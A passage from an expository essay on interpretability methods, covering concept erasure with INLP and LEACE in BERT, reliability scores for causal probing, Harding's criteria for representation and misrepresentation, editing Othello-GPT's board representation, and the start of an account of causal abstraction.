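| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
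| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could tell where phrases start and end far better than chance, yet removing that information did no damage. They conclude that decodability doesn't predict use, and they report no significant correlation between probe accuracy and damage (p = 0.871). With only six properties, the test could hardly have detected a correlation, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence. That result holds only for the last layer, though. When they hid the word and removed the properties from earlier layers, phrase boundaries mattered most in layers 5 to 7.

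Removing part of speech caused the kind of errors one would expect. BERT's accuracy at predicting a hidden word fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. It replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, it predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards. A network that had merely become worse at everything would be unlikely to confuse these categories so often.

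The evidence on grammatical dependency is much weaker. INLP removed 738 directions to erase it from BERT's vectors, which have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal, so that comparison gives no evidence either way.

### Traces that a linear method can't see

INLP and LEACE remove only information that a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

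If the downstream system decodes the property non-linearly, the test gives a false negative. Consider again the case in which the first two numbers in h(s) are each +1 or −1, and the subject is plural when their signs agree. The average plural vector and the average singular vector are both zero in these two positions, so LEACE changes nothing there. A network whose next layer multiplies the two numbers would go on producing the right verb, and the researcher would conclude that it doesn't use number. (Even a linear score can keep some information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't stop a score from ranking one group above the other more often than chance.)

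Erasure can also target non-linear probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural-network probe and uses its gradients, which show how its prediction changes with the activations, to move each vector towards the surface where the probe gives both labels equal probability. Unlike INLP, the method can repeat this step without removing dimensions. But a different kind of non-linear probe may still recover the property. *LEACE* reports that this happened with earlier non-linear erasure methods, and conjectures that no practical method can hide a property from every non-linear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the vector could hold the property in encrypted form.

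Harding's test requires the information to be hidden only from probes that are plausible proxies for the downstream system, not from every conceivable probe. That makes the problem smaller, but the test then depends heavily on how networks decode information, which is still unsettled.

### Damage to other properties

When an edit removes too much, the error is a false positive: the output gets worse because the network has lost something else that it needed. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment to see how much of the original damage was of this kind. These are BERT's word accuracies, again from 94% without an edit and with the word visible:

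| Method | Dependency removed | Random baseline | Fine part of speech removed | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 4.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In this run, INLP needed 779 projections for dependency and 765 for fine part of speech, and removing the same number of random directions did more harm than removing the property. By the original study's standard, INLP gives no evidence that the model uses either property. Mean projection and LEACE needed 41 and 45 directions, and the damage they caused clearly exceeded the baseline.

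So BERT seems to use both properties, but far less than the first results suggested. For dependency, the loss fell from 87 points to 7 with LEACE. Part of speech now matters more than dependency, the reverse of the first results. Mean projection and LEACE differ by 7 points on dependency, although both methods aim to make the averages equal and left a probe with the same accuracy. Much of that gap probably comes from other information they remove.

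Random directions are also a weak baseline. Removing 41 random directions out of 768 hardly affects BERT, so removing almost any 41 directions that the network relies on would do more damage. Beating this baseline shows that the removed directions matter, but it doesn't show that they matter because they encode grammatical dependency.

A second check by Elazar and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the edit removed only the target property. They added a code for the correct label to each edited vector and retrained the final step of word prediction to use it. If accuracy had fallen because the network lost that property, it should recover. Accuracy recovered to 97% for coarse part of speech but only 74% for dependency, a sign that INLP had removed other useful information. When the later study restored the dependency labels, accuracy recovered to about 97% after LEACE and 87% after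 INLP. Full recovery doesn't prove that the edit removed nothing else, because retraining lets the network make up for other losses too.

A more direct remedy is to build the control condition into the edit. Harding suggests adjusting h(s) step by step until a probe for Z gives every label the same probability, while penalizing changes in the predictions of probes for other properties. As far as she knew, nobody had tried ablating a property in this way. A method called SPLINCE has a similar aim but uses algebra. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes it as erasing a property linearly while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. This suits fairness work, where the aim is to keep a classifier accurate. In a test of use, however, the researcher is looking for a loss of performance, which SPLINCE could prevent, so it would make more sense to protect some other property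 instead.

### Later layers that make up for the loss

When information is removed from an early layer, later layers can recover some of it. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one layer at a time and then trained probes on the layers after it. With the word visible, editing any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while editing the upper layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points. INLP leaves non-linear traces of the information, which later layers may turn back into a form that a linear probe can read. Harding raises the related worry that a network may have back-up mechanisms that take over when one route fails.

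In both cases the output stays good even though the network would normally have used the information, so the test gives a false negative. The network doesn't always recover the information, though. When the word was hidden, removing part of speech from the second layer left probes on later layers with an accuracy of only 33% to 42%.

*LEACE* deals with this by erasing the property at every layer, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. Because an edit to one layer changes the vectors that reach the next, the procedure fits and applies the edit for the first layer, computes the second layer from the edited vectors, fits the next edit to those, and so on. INLP can't do this because its damage adds up across layers until the model produces gibberish.

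Using LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model, raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions at every layer left the loss at 0.69. The same procedure raised Pythia 12B's loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a predictor would get on the same text if it ignored context and knew only how common each token is. A model that had lost only part of speech should do better than that predictor, so even LEACE probably does other damage when it acts on every layer. An older method, spectral attribute removal, did more harm to every model in the comparison.

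Scrubbing also tests something broader than the Use criterion, which concerns one pattern of activations h(D). Because scrubbing edits every layer, it can show that a network uses part of speech somewhere, but not which layer's pattern the network relied on. Harding suggests editing only one layer and looking for an effect before the final output. Researchers can do this with the logit lens, which applies the network's own final step to an intermediate layer to show which word the network would predict at that point. If the prediction shifts in the next layer and shifts back later, the network used the information and then compensated for its loss.

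### Scoring the interventions

Until recently, each paper used its own checks on whether an edit had removed enough of the target information and left enough of the rest intact. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed common scores. They train "validation probes", which play no part in making the edit, and compare the probes' predictions before and after the edit using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

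Completeness measures how fully the edit reached its goal. If the goal is removal, a validation probe should end up giving each of the k labels the same probability, and the score is

completeness = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × distance from equal probabilities

Selectivity here measures how little the edit changed the predictions for another property:

selectivity = 1 − distance between the predictions before and after / largest possible distance

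Selectivity here is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured with control tasks. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that does nothing scores low despite its perfect selectivity. Low completeness makes false negatives more likely, and low selectivity makes false positives more likely.

Completeness is stricter than the ablate condition. If an edit lowers a probe's probability for "singular" from 0.99 to 0.9, it meets the ablate condition for that probe. But the new probability is still 0.4 away from 0.5, so completeness is only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

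Canby and colleagues tested BERT on choosing "locks" over "lock" in sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target property was the number of the subject, and the property to protect was the number of the noun just before the gap. Some of the methods removed the subject's number, and others replaced it with the opposite value. In the last layer, at each method's most reliable setting, they found:

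| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Replacement, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replacement, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

No method did well in every layer. The non-linear replacement methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the removal methods ranked last in almost every layer. The selectivity scores cover only one other property, so damage to anything else could go undetected.

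The more reliable edits also tended to hurt BERT's choice of verb more. Canby and colleagues take this as support for their scores, since a cleaner edit should have a larger effect if BERT uses the subject's number. They do not claim that BERT uses it, and their argument would be circular if they then used the size of the effect to prove that it does.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to newer models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It reports that its new method achieved perfect completeness, and that the method was more reliable than AlterRep and FGSM in most tests. FGSM was more selective in one test of agreement.

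### Activations that no input produces

The contrast between INLP and AlterRep is surprising, because the two used the same trained classifiers. INLP moves a vector onto the boundary between singular and plural, and AlterRep moves it to the other side. Canby and colleagues think that the boundary is the problem. Making "boy" plural gives "boys", and the network has processed many sentences of that kind, but no English sentence corresponds to "boy" with its number removed. The edited vector may therefore lie in a region that real inputs never produce, where neither the validation probes nor the downstream system was trained.

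INLP's completeness may be low because the method left information behind, or because the validation probes are making confident predictions on vectors unlike any they were trained on. Leftover non-linear information probably isn't the whole explanation, since linear validation probes showed the same trends.

The main danger in the test of use is a false positive. Suppose a network encodes grammatical number as a value that is always close to +1 or −1. Removing the information sets that value to 0. A downstream system that has never received a 0 there might give "is" and "are" equal probabilities, as the test assumes, or it might produce something unrelated to either. Harding notes that this strange behaviour can build up over the remaining layers, so the risk is greatest for edits to early layers.

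Researchers can catch the cruder cases by checking that the damage takes the expected form. Removing grammatical number, for example, should not shift "is" to "was". Keeping the edit small also helps, but LEACE minimises only the average change, and even the smallest change that removes the difference between two clusters can move a vector into the empty space between them. Canby and colleagues favour setting the property to a value that real sentences have instead of removing it. The researcher then changes singular to plural inside the network and checks whether the verb changes too.

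## Misrepresentation: giving the network a wrong or a corrected value

An experimenter who switches a vector from singular to plural gives the network a false value. Harding's third criterion, Misrepresentation, concerns false values that the network produces by itself, and is meant to explain why the network fails. If BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, replacing the false value with the true one should improve its output. An experimenter can test this.

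### A wrong value and a missing one

Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. If a layer's activations carry no information about part of speech, the layer doesn't represent part of speech on any input. BERT might still reject good sentences, but not because this layer confused a noun with a verb. Misrepresentation requires an informative pattern. Most of the vectors in h(D) indicate the right part of speech, and the downstream system relies on them, but it processes one input as though that input had a different label. In the same way, a road sign turned the wrong way misleads drivers because road signs usually point the right way.

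Some definitions of information rule out such errors. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that on Dretske's definition a state carries the information that something is the case only if the state makes it certain. No vector could then carry false information. Dretske avoids this problem by defining what a state represents by the information it carried at the end of a learning period, so the state can keep its content when it later occurs in error. Harding doesn't need this restriction, because her measures of information already allow a vector to strongly indicate something false.

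### The modify and correct interventions

Correcting a value requires some way to say which value the downstream system takes a vector to have. Harding again uses proxies, the probes that stand in for the downstream system. The system counts as interpreting h(s) as a label distribution q_Z(s) if every successful proxy predicts q_Z(s) from h(s). An edit a then meets the modify condition if it moves every successful proxy closer to a distribution that the experimenter has chosen:

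D_KL(q_Z(s) ‖ g_Z(a(h(s)))) < D_KL(q_Z(s) ‖ g_Z(h(s)))

If q_Z(s) assigns probability 1 to one label, the divergence is −log₂ of the probability that the proxy assigns to that label. Suppose the noun is singular, the experimenter's target is "plural", and a proxy assigns "plural" a probability of 0.01. The divergence is then 6.6 bits. An edit that raises the probability to 0.05 lowers the divergence to 4.3 bits and meets the condition for that proxy, even though the proxy still assigns "singular" a probability of 0.95.

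This edit also makes the proxy less certain, so it meets the ablate condition from the test of use. An edit that takes the proxy all the way to the other label meets the divergence condition but not the ablate condition. If the probability of "plural" goes from 0.01 to 0.99, the proxy is as certain as before, so the edit hasn't removed any information, but the divergence has fallen to 0.01 bits. Harding considers it an advantage that small edits can meet the divergence condition, because they are less likely to disturb other properties. A researcher who wants to see what the network does with the opposite value still needs the larger edit.

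A modify intervention meets the modify condition for Z and the control condition for every other property, so the predictions of the proxies for those other properties barely change. A correct intervention is a modify intervention whose target is the true label distribution p_Z(s). Under Harding's test, h(s) misrepresents Z if and only if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way. She recommends running this test on inputs the network gets wrong, whereas the test of use works best on inputs it gets right.

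Taken literally, the definition doesn't require the vector to favour a wrong label before the edit. Suppose every proxy gives "noun" a probability of 0.8 for a noun, and an edit raises this to 0.95 and improves BERT's output. The original vector then counts as misrepresenting the word, even though the proxies already predicted the right label. Researchers can rule out such cases by first checking that the proxies confidently predict a wrong label. They also need to establish Information beforehand, because the modify condition applies to all successful proxies, and if a property has none, every edit meets the condition trivially.

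### Testing the explanation of the "waltzes" error

To test this explanation, a researcher would choose a layer, train several part-of-speech probes on it and check that they classify the vector at "waltzes" as a verb. She would then edit the vector until they classify it as a noun, while holding other properties steady, and run the remaining layers. This would support the explanation if BERT gave "grammatical" a higher probability than before the edit.

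Harding wants the test run on each component separately. The choice of component matters in BERT because the classifier takes its input only from the first position in the last layer. Correcting the last layer's vector at "waltzes" therefore can't change the classifier's output, whatever that vector represents. The correction has to be made early enough for later layers to carry the new value to the first position.

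The phrase "in an expected way" matters here too, because an edit might raise the probability of "grammatical" for any sentence. One could check this by making the same correction in "John danced waltzes across room the", which is ungrammatical for another reason. If BERT then classifies that sentence as grammatical, the edit has probably done something other than correct a part of speech.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts conditions close to Information and Use but rejects the Misrepresentation criterion, because the same representation can produce success or failure depending on the algorithm that uses it. Someone who aligns a good map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a map that is correct only about the highways will serve a driver who never leaves them. Yetman concludes that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains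 anything on its own, so a list of criteria for representation can omit misrepresentation.

Harding's test does take the algorithm into account. It keeps the downstream system fixed and changes one vector, so it checks whether the wrong value caused the failure given how this network uses that value. But the test can miss an error, as Yetman's maps show. Correcting the side streets on the highway driver's map won't improve his journey. And if a traveller reads a map backwards, an error on the map might cancel his own, in which case correcting it would make him do worse. Harding allows for some of this when she writes that acting on an incorrect representation typically, though not always, harms performance. Improvement after a correction is therefore good evidence of misrepresentation, but a lack of improvement is only weak evidence against it.

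### Errors that an experimenter causes

The patching test that Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose starts with two inputs, x and s. The activations h(x) contain no useful information about the property Z, while h(s) do. The experimenter patches the information from h(s) into h(x), and Z is misrepresentable if this predictably makes the model more likely to mistake x for an input that has Z. Their gloss is that experimenters can causally intervene on representations, and a footnote links this to causal abstraction. (The wording suits a feature that an input has or lacks, such as being about medicine. It suits grammatical number less well, because the vector for "dog" carries as much information about number as the vector for "dogs".)

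Harding starts with an output that is already wrong and tries to repair it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi create an error, and they could do so in a network that had never made one. Three different claims are easy to confuse here:

- Error is possible: some vector could stand for a false value.
- Error can be induced: the network acts on a false value when an experimenter inserts it.
- Error explains a failure: the network produced a false value by itself, and its output was wrong for that reason.

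If a false value explains an actual failure, error is possible. It is less clear whether an induced error also shows this. A trained network always computes the same h(s) from the same s, so h(s) can't be wrong on one run and right on the next. If the network gets the property right on every input in D, the only false values are those experimenters insert. Harding's criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible "at least in principle", and she doesn't say whether inserted values count.

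Geiger and colleagues built a three-digit adder whose second hidden unit computes i + j + k and alone determines the output. For the input (1, 2, 3), the unit holds 6. If an experimenter replaces this with 9, the value the unit holds for (2, 3, 4), the network outputs 9, as if the digits had been different. The unit behaves much as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require. But it holds the right sum for every input, so a correct intervention would have no wrong value to replace.

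An induced error shows more than causal influence. Almost any large disturbance changes what a network does, but replacing singular with plural should change "barks" to "bark" and leave the tense alone. Such a specific change is strong evidence that the network uses the value as information about number. But the test of use already requires this match between the edit and its effect, so the patching test mostly adds evidence of use. It can't distinguish a unit that is always right from one that is sometimes wrong.

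Giving the network a wrong value can still supply part of an explanation. Suppose a researcher changes the vector for a noun to look like a verb's, in a sentence that BERT accepts, and BERT then rejects the sentence. This would show that such an error is enough to cause the failure seen with "waltzes". She would still have to show that the vector for "waltzes" contained the error in the original run.

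### Patching from a matched input

The simplest way to change a value is to find an input s′ that differs from s only in Z, then replace h(s) with h(s′). Pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun come close to this. If the inputs are matched in everything but Z, the patch seems guaranteed to be a modify intervention. Harding objects that, in practice, such pairs are hard to find outside simple settings.

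She also objects in principle that patching from s′ gives the network the true value for s′ only if h(s′) represents that value correctly, and that it preserves the other properties only if the network represents them the same way in both runs. Matching the inputs doesn't guarantee either condition. Networks sometimes respond very differently to inputs that people can barely tell apart, and an account of representation should help to explain such failures.

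The problem is worst for corrections. Suppose BERT accepts "John danced tangos across the room", and a researcher copies the vector at "tangos" into the run with "waltzes". If BERT now accepts the sentence with "waltzes", she has learned the effect of using the "tangos" vector. She wanted to know the effect of correcting only the part of speech, but the patch also changed the word's identity and anything else that BERT encodes differently for the two words. BERT's correct answer on the "tangos" sentence makes it plausible that BERT represented that word as a noun, as Harding grants, but BERT could have reached the answer in some other way.

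### Gradient steps on a probe's loss

Gradient-based editing needs no second input. The experimenter trains a probe, chooses a target label, and computes how the probe's loss for that label would change if each number in h(s) changed slightly. She then moves the vector a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats:

h⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(s) = h⁽ᵏ⁾(s) − α ∇L(h⁽ᵏ⁾(s))

Here h⁽ᵏ⁾(s) is the vector after k steps and α sets the size of each step. This is the same procedure that trains a network, except that it changes the activations instead of the weights. It approximates a "correct" intervention if the target is the true label, and another "modify" intervention if the target is a false one.

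For a linear probe with two labels, every step goes in the same direction. If w is the direction that favours the target label and p is the probability the probe currently assigns to that label, each step adds α(1 − p)w to the vector. The steps shrink as p approaches 1, and together they have the same effect as adding a single multiple of w. A non-linear probe's gradient can change direction between steps, so several steps may be necessary.

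This procedure can also change other properties. In the two-number example from the test of use, a probe for grammatical number has weights (0.6, 0.8), and the vector (2, 1) has a score of 2, which means "plural". The shortest edit that gives an equally strong "singular", with a score of −2, subtracts 2.4 from the first entry and 3.2 from the second, leaving (−0.4, −2.2). If the downstream system reads tense from the sign of the second entry, the edit also changes past to present.

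Harding's remedy is the penalty that she also suggests for ablations. It adds a term to the loss for each property Y that should stay the same:

L(h⁽ᵏ⁾(s)) = L_CE(p_Z(s), g_Z(h⁽ᵏ⁾(s))) + Σ λ_Y L_CE(g_Y(h⁽⁰⁾(s)), g_Y(h⁽ᵏ⁾(s)))

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, h⁽⁰⁾(s) is the vector before any edit, and λ_Y is the weight the experimenter gives to Y. The extra terms have no effect on the first step, because the vector hasn't moved, but afterwards they penalise changes in the other probes' predictions. In the example, a strict penalty on tense would keep the second coordinate at 1 and lower the first from 2 to about −4.7. Grammatical number is now singular and tense is intact. But the vector has moved a distance of 6.7 instead of 4, which raises the risk that it ends up where no real input would put it.

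The edit may also change the probe's reading without changing anything that the downstream system responds to. One can check for this by looking at the output.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing which squares hold discs and what colour those discs are.

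Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". It has eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model's top-ranked next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained one. They also trained a version on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on ordinary games was 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised sequences.

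They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misread at least 20% of squares in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer did much better, misreading only 1.7% of squares after the seventh layer. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself. This is somewhat less worrying because the same kind of probe misread 26.2% of squares after the untrained network's seventh layer. Changing the board inside the network provides better evidence.

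Li and colleagues took a position from a game, chose one square and moved the activations by gradient steps until the probe predicted a different disc there. They edited only the vector at the latest move, so the vectors at earlier moves and in earlier layers still carried information about the real board. In one example, the next layer undid the change. They therefore edited the vector after the fourth layer, ran the next layer, edited again, and repeated this through the last layer. After a few rounds, the later layers stopped restoring the old disc.

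To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of the network's top predictions, and added up the illegal moves among those predictions and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one. In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Patching a whole vector couldn't have done this, because there is no game with such a board to copy the vector from.

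Li and colleagues found that editing only the last few layers didn't work. The probe's output matched the new board, but the network didn't have enough layers left to work out the new moves. This is evidence that repeated edits don't simply write new move predictions into the activations, since editing the last few layers should then have been enough. The effects on individual moves also fit the rules. Changing a disc that a move depended on made that move less likely, but if the move trapped discs along two lines, changing one line didn't rule it out.

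In their appendix, they also tried penalising changes to the other squares, much as Harding's extra loss terms later did. They tested nine weights for the penalty. With no penalty, the average in this set-up was 0.22 errors. One weight lowered it slightly to 0.19, and the others raised it to between 0.31 and 0.77. They concluded that the penalty doesn't clearly help. Since they measured the effect on moves and not on the probes' readings of other squares, this doesn't show how well the unpenalised edits met the control condition. But edits that badly scrambled the rest of the board are very unlikely to have led to so few errors.

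### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded from the failure of the linear probes that the network's encoding of the board was essentially non-linear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear encoding in the same network by changing the labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes for these labels were 90.9% accurate at the first point tested and reached 99.6%, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%.

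Linear probes did poorly on colour for the same reason they missed number when it depended on whether two signs agreed. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Even if a network encodes ownership and turn linearly, a weighted sum of the two won't give the colour. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%, close to what the linear colour probes achieved.

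With the right labels, editing becomes very simple. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues add a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations. They compared this with gradient steps on a non-linear probe, again counting errors against the altered board:

| Change to one square | No edit | Gradient steps | Adding a direction |
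|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the owner of a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Making an occupied square empty | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Nanda and colleagues call the second edit "erasing", but it gives the network the false information that the square is empty, whereas an ablation would leave it with no information about the square. As in the earlier experiments, they had to edit several layers before the predictions changed.

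They found a related direction for discs that had just changed colour. Subtracting it for one such disc lowered the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The effect is weaker than that of editing ownership directly, but it suggests the network also uses information about which discs its latest move captured.

Both sets of experiments meet the Information criterion. They also make a strong case for Use, because the moves changed in the way the altered board required, although neither set included Harding's ablation. They induced errors in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, since each altered board did not match the game being played. But editing activations towards a false board can't show that the network had misrepresented the real board before the edit.

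Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the evidence to seven language models trained on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, which could be matched to the real board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier work that such models learn the board's layout. It is strong evidence for Information, but it doesn't show that a model uses the board or misrepresents it. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, who proposed stricter tests of whether a model's internal picture is coherent. On Othello, navigation and logic puzzles, they found that models which did well on existing tests differed in how coherent that picture was.

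### Errors that Othello-GPT makes by itself

Possible cases of real misrepresentation appear late in the game. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the 30th move onwards, the predictions were often correct at an earlier layer than the probes' readings of the board. The probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game, and in a growing share of positions they misread at least one square at every layer.

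The network still uses the board at this stage. When Nanda and colleagues changed single squares in late positions, the average fell from 1.99 errors to 0.11. They suggest the network also has simpler methods for the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. They can't tell whether it tracks the board poorly because it has these methods, or developed them because it couldn't track the board well.

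If the probes are right about these positions, the network sometimes has a false value for a square and still predicts the legal moves. Under Harding's test, this wouldn't be misrepresentation, because correcting the square can't improve predictions that are already right. Alternatively, the probes may be misreading squares that the downstream system reads correctly.

Testing for misrepresentation requires cases where the network fails, and a network whose top prediction is illegal only once in 10,000 times provides very few. Li and colleagues trained another version on about 140,000 games between human players, setting aside a fifth of them for validation. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even at the best layer the non-linear probes misclassified 9.4% of squares. A researcher could collect the illegal moves it predicts and select those where several probes confidently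 misclassify a square that determines whether the move is legal. She could then correct that square's value in the activations and check whether the network still predicts the move. She would probably have to repeat the correction over several layers, because a false value that is also present in earlier layers could return, as the true value did when Li and colleagues edited a single layer.

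## Causal abstraction: matching a network's parts to an algorithm's variables

Correcting one square inside Othello-GPT would test a claim about a single property, but explanations of how a network solves a task usually involve several properties and the steps that combine them. For example, one hypothesis about the network that adds three digits is that it first adds two of them, then adds the third to that intermediate sum. Causal abstraction defines what would make such a hypothesis true. It compares a network with an algorithm by changing matching parts of both and checking whether the effects match.

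The theory began outside neural network research. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, studied when two descriptions of one system agree, such as a description of a gas by its molecules' motions and another by its temperature and pressure. Beckers and Halpern (2018) proposed stricter definitions in *Abstracting Causal Models*. Geiger and colleagues applied the theory to neural networks in 2021, in the paper with the three-digit adder, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, made it general enough to cover most interpretability methods. Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theory to Harding's three criteria in their paper on computational explanation.

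### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a function for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. Many algorithms fit this description, as do neural networks, whose variables are their units and whose functions come from their weights. The experimenter sets the input variables, and the functions determine the rest. Run(M) is the resulting list of values for all the variables in a model M.

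The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which the psychologist Premack introduced in 1983. A participant sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. They do if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Psychologists use the task to test for abstract thought because it requires comparing relations and not just objects. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but pigeons and other primates have not.

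An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Let same(a, b) be 1 if a and b are equal and 0 otherwise:

B₁ = same(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = same(A₃, A₄)

C = same(B₁, B₂)

Each A is 0 or 1. For the faces, 1 could mean smiling and 0 frowning. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. If we fix B₂ at 1 and leave the input at (1, 1, 1, 0), C becomes 1, although the two faces still differ. B₂ no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, but C still depends on B₂. Patching is a hard intervention whose constant comes from a run on another input, called the source. The input that the model is processing is called the base. Patching B₂ from the source (1, 1, 1, 1) sets it to 1.

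### When one causal model abstracts another

Simplifying a causal model can make it wrong. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and Rubenstein and colleagues recall that experiments on it gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet can raise the total by raising either one, so the same change in total cholesterol can have opposite effects on heart disease, and a model that keeps only the total can't predict which effect a diet will have.

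Rubenstein and colleagues' test for a faithful simplification is called exact transformation. Let L be the low-level model, such as a network, and H the high-level model, such as an algorithm. (H no longer stands for entropy here.) The test needs two maps. The map τ turns a full list of values for L's variables into a list of values for H's variables, and ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

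τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L_i is the low-level model after intervention i. Beckers and Halpern explain the equation as two routes to the same place. On one route, we intervene on L, run it and translate the result into H's variables. On the other, we translate the intervention first and then run H. The two models agree if both routes always give the same result. (Rubenstein and colleagues' original equation compares probability distributions. This version is for deterministic systems.)

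The map ω must also send at least one intervention on L to each intervention on H. It must preserve order as well, so if one low-level intervention contains another, its translation must contain the other's translation.

Whether two models match depends on which interventions we allow. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 voters in three groups of 33 decide how to vote after a campaign airs one, both or neither of two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only each group's total vote and the winner. The models match if we may intervene only on the advertisements. Forcing one voter to vote yes has no clear counterpart in the high-level model, because it doesn't determine her group's total.

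Beckers and Halpern think exact transformation is too permissive. It lets us choose ω separately from τ, so a convenient choice of ω can hide important differences between the interventions on the two models. They expect a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion and describes it as particularly useful for AI models.

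To build a constructive abstraction, we sort the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and put any that we don't need into a leftover group. For each high-level variable X, we choose a map π_X from the values of its group to the values of X. These maps determine τ and ω. Setting all the variables in X's group counts as setting X to the value that π_X assigns to their values. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the equation for exact transformation holds with these maps.

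The network and the algorithm don't need similar connections. Geiger and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer can have an abstraction with very few connections.

### A network built by hand

In their paper with Harding, Geiger and colleagues give a small network that implements the equality algorithm. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. ReLU(n) is the larger of n and 0, so it turns negative numbers into 0. The units of the first hidden layer are

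u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one unit in each row is positive, and the two add up to the size of the difference between the inputs. Call these sums p = u₁ + u₂ and q = u₃ + u₄. The second hidden layer and the output are

v₁ = ReLU(p − q), v₂ = ReLU(q − p), v₃ = p, v₄ = q

y = ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 0.99v₃ − 0.99v₄)

An output of 0 means "same" and a positive output means "different". Since v₁ + v₂ is the size of the difference between p and q, we can write the output as

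y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

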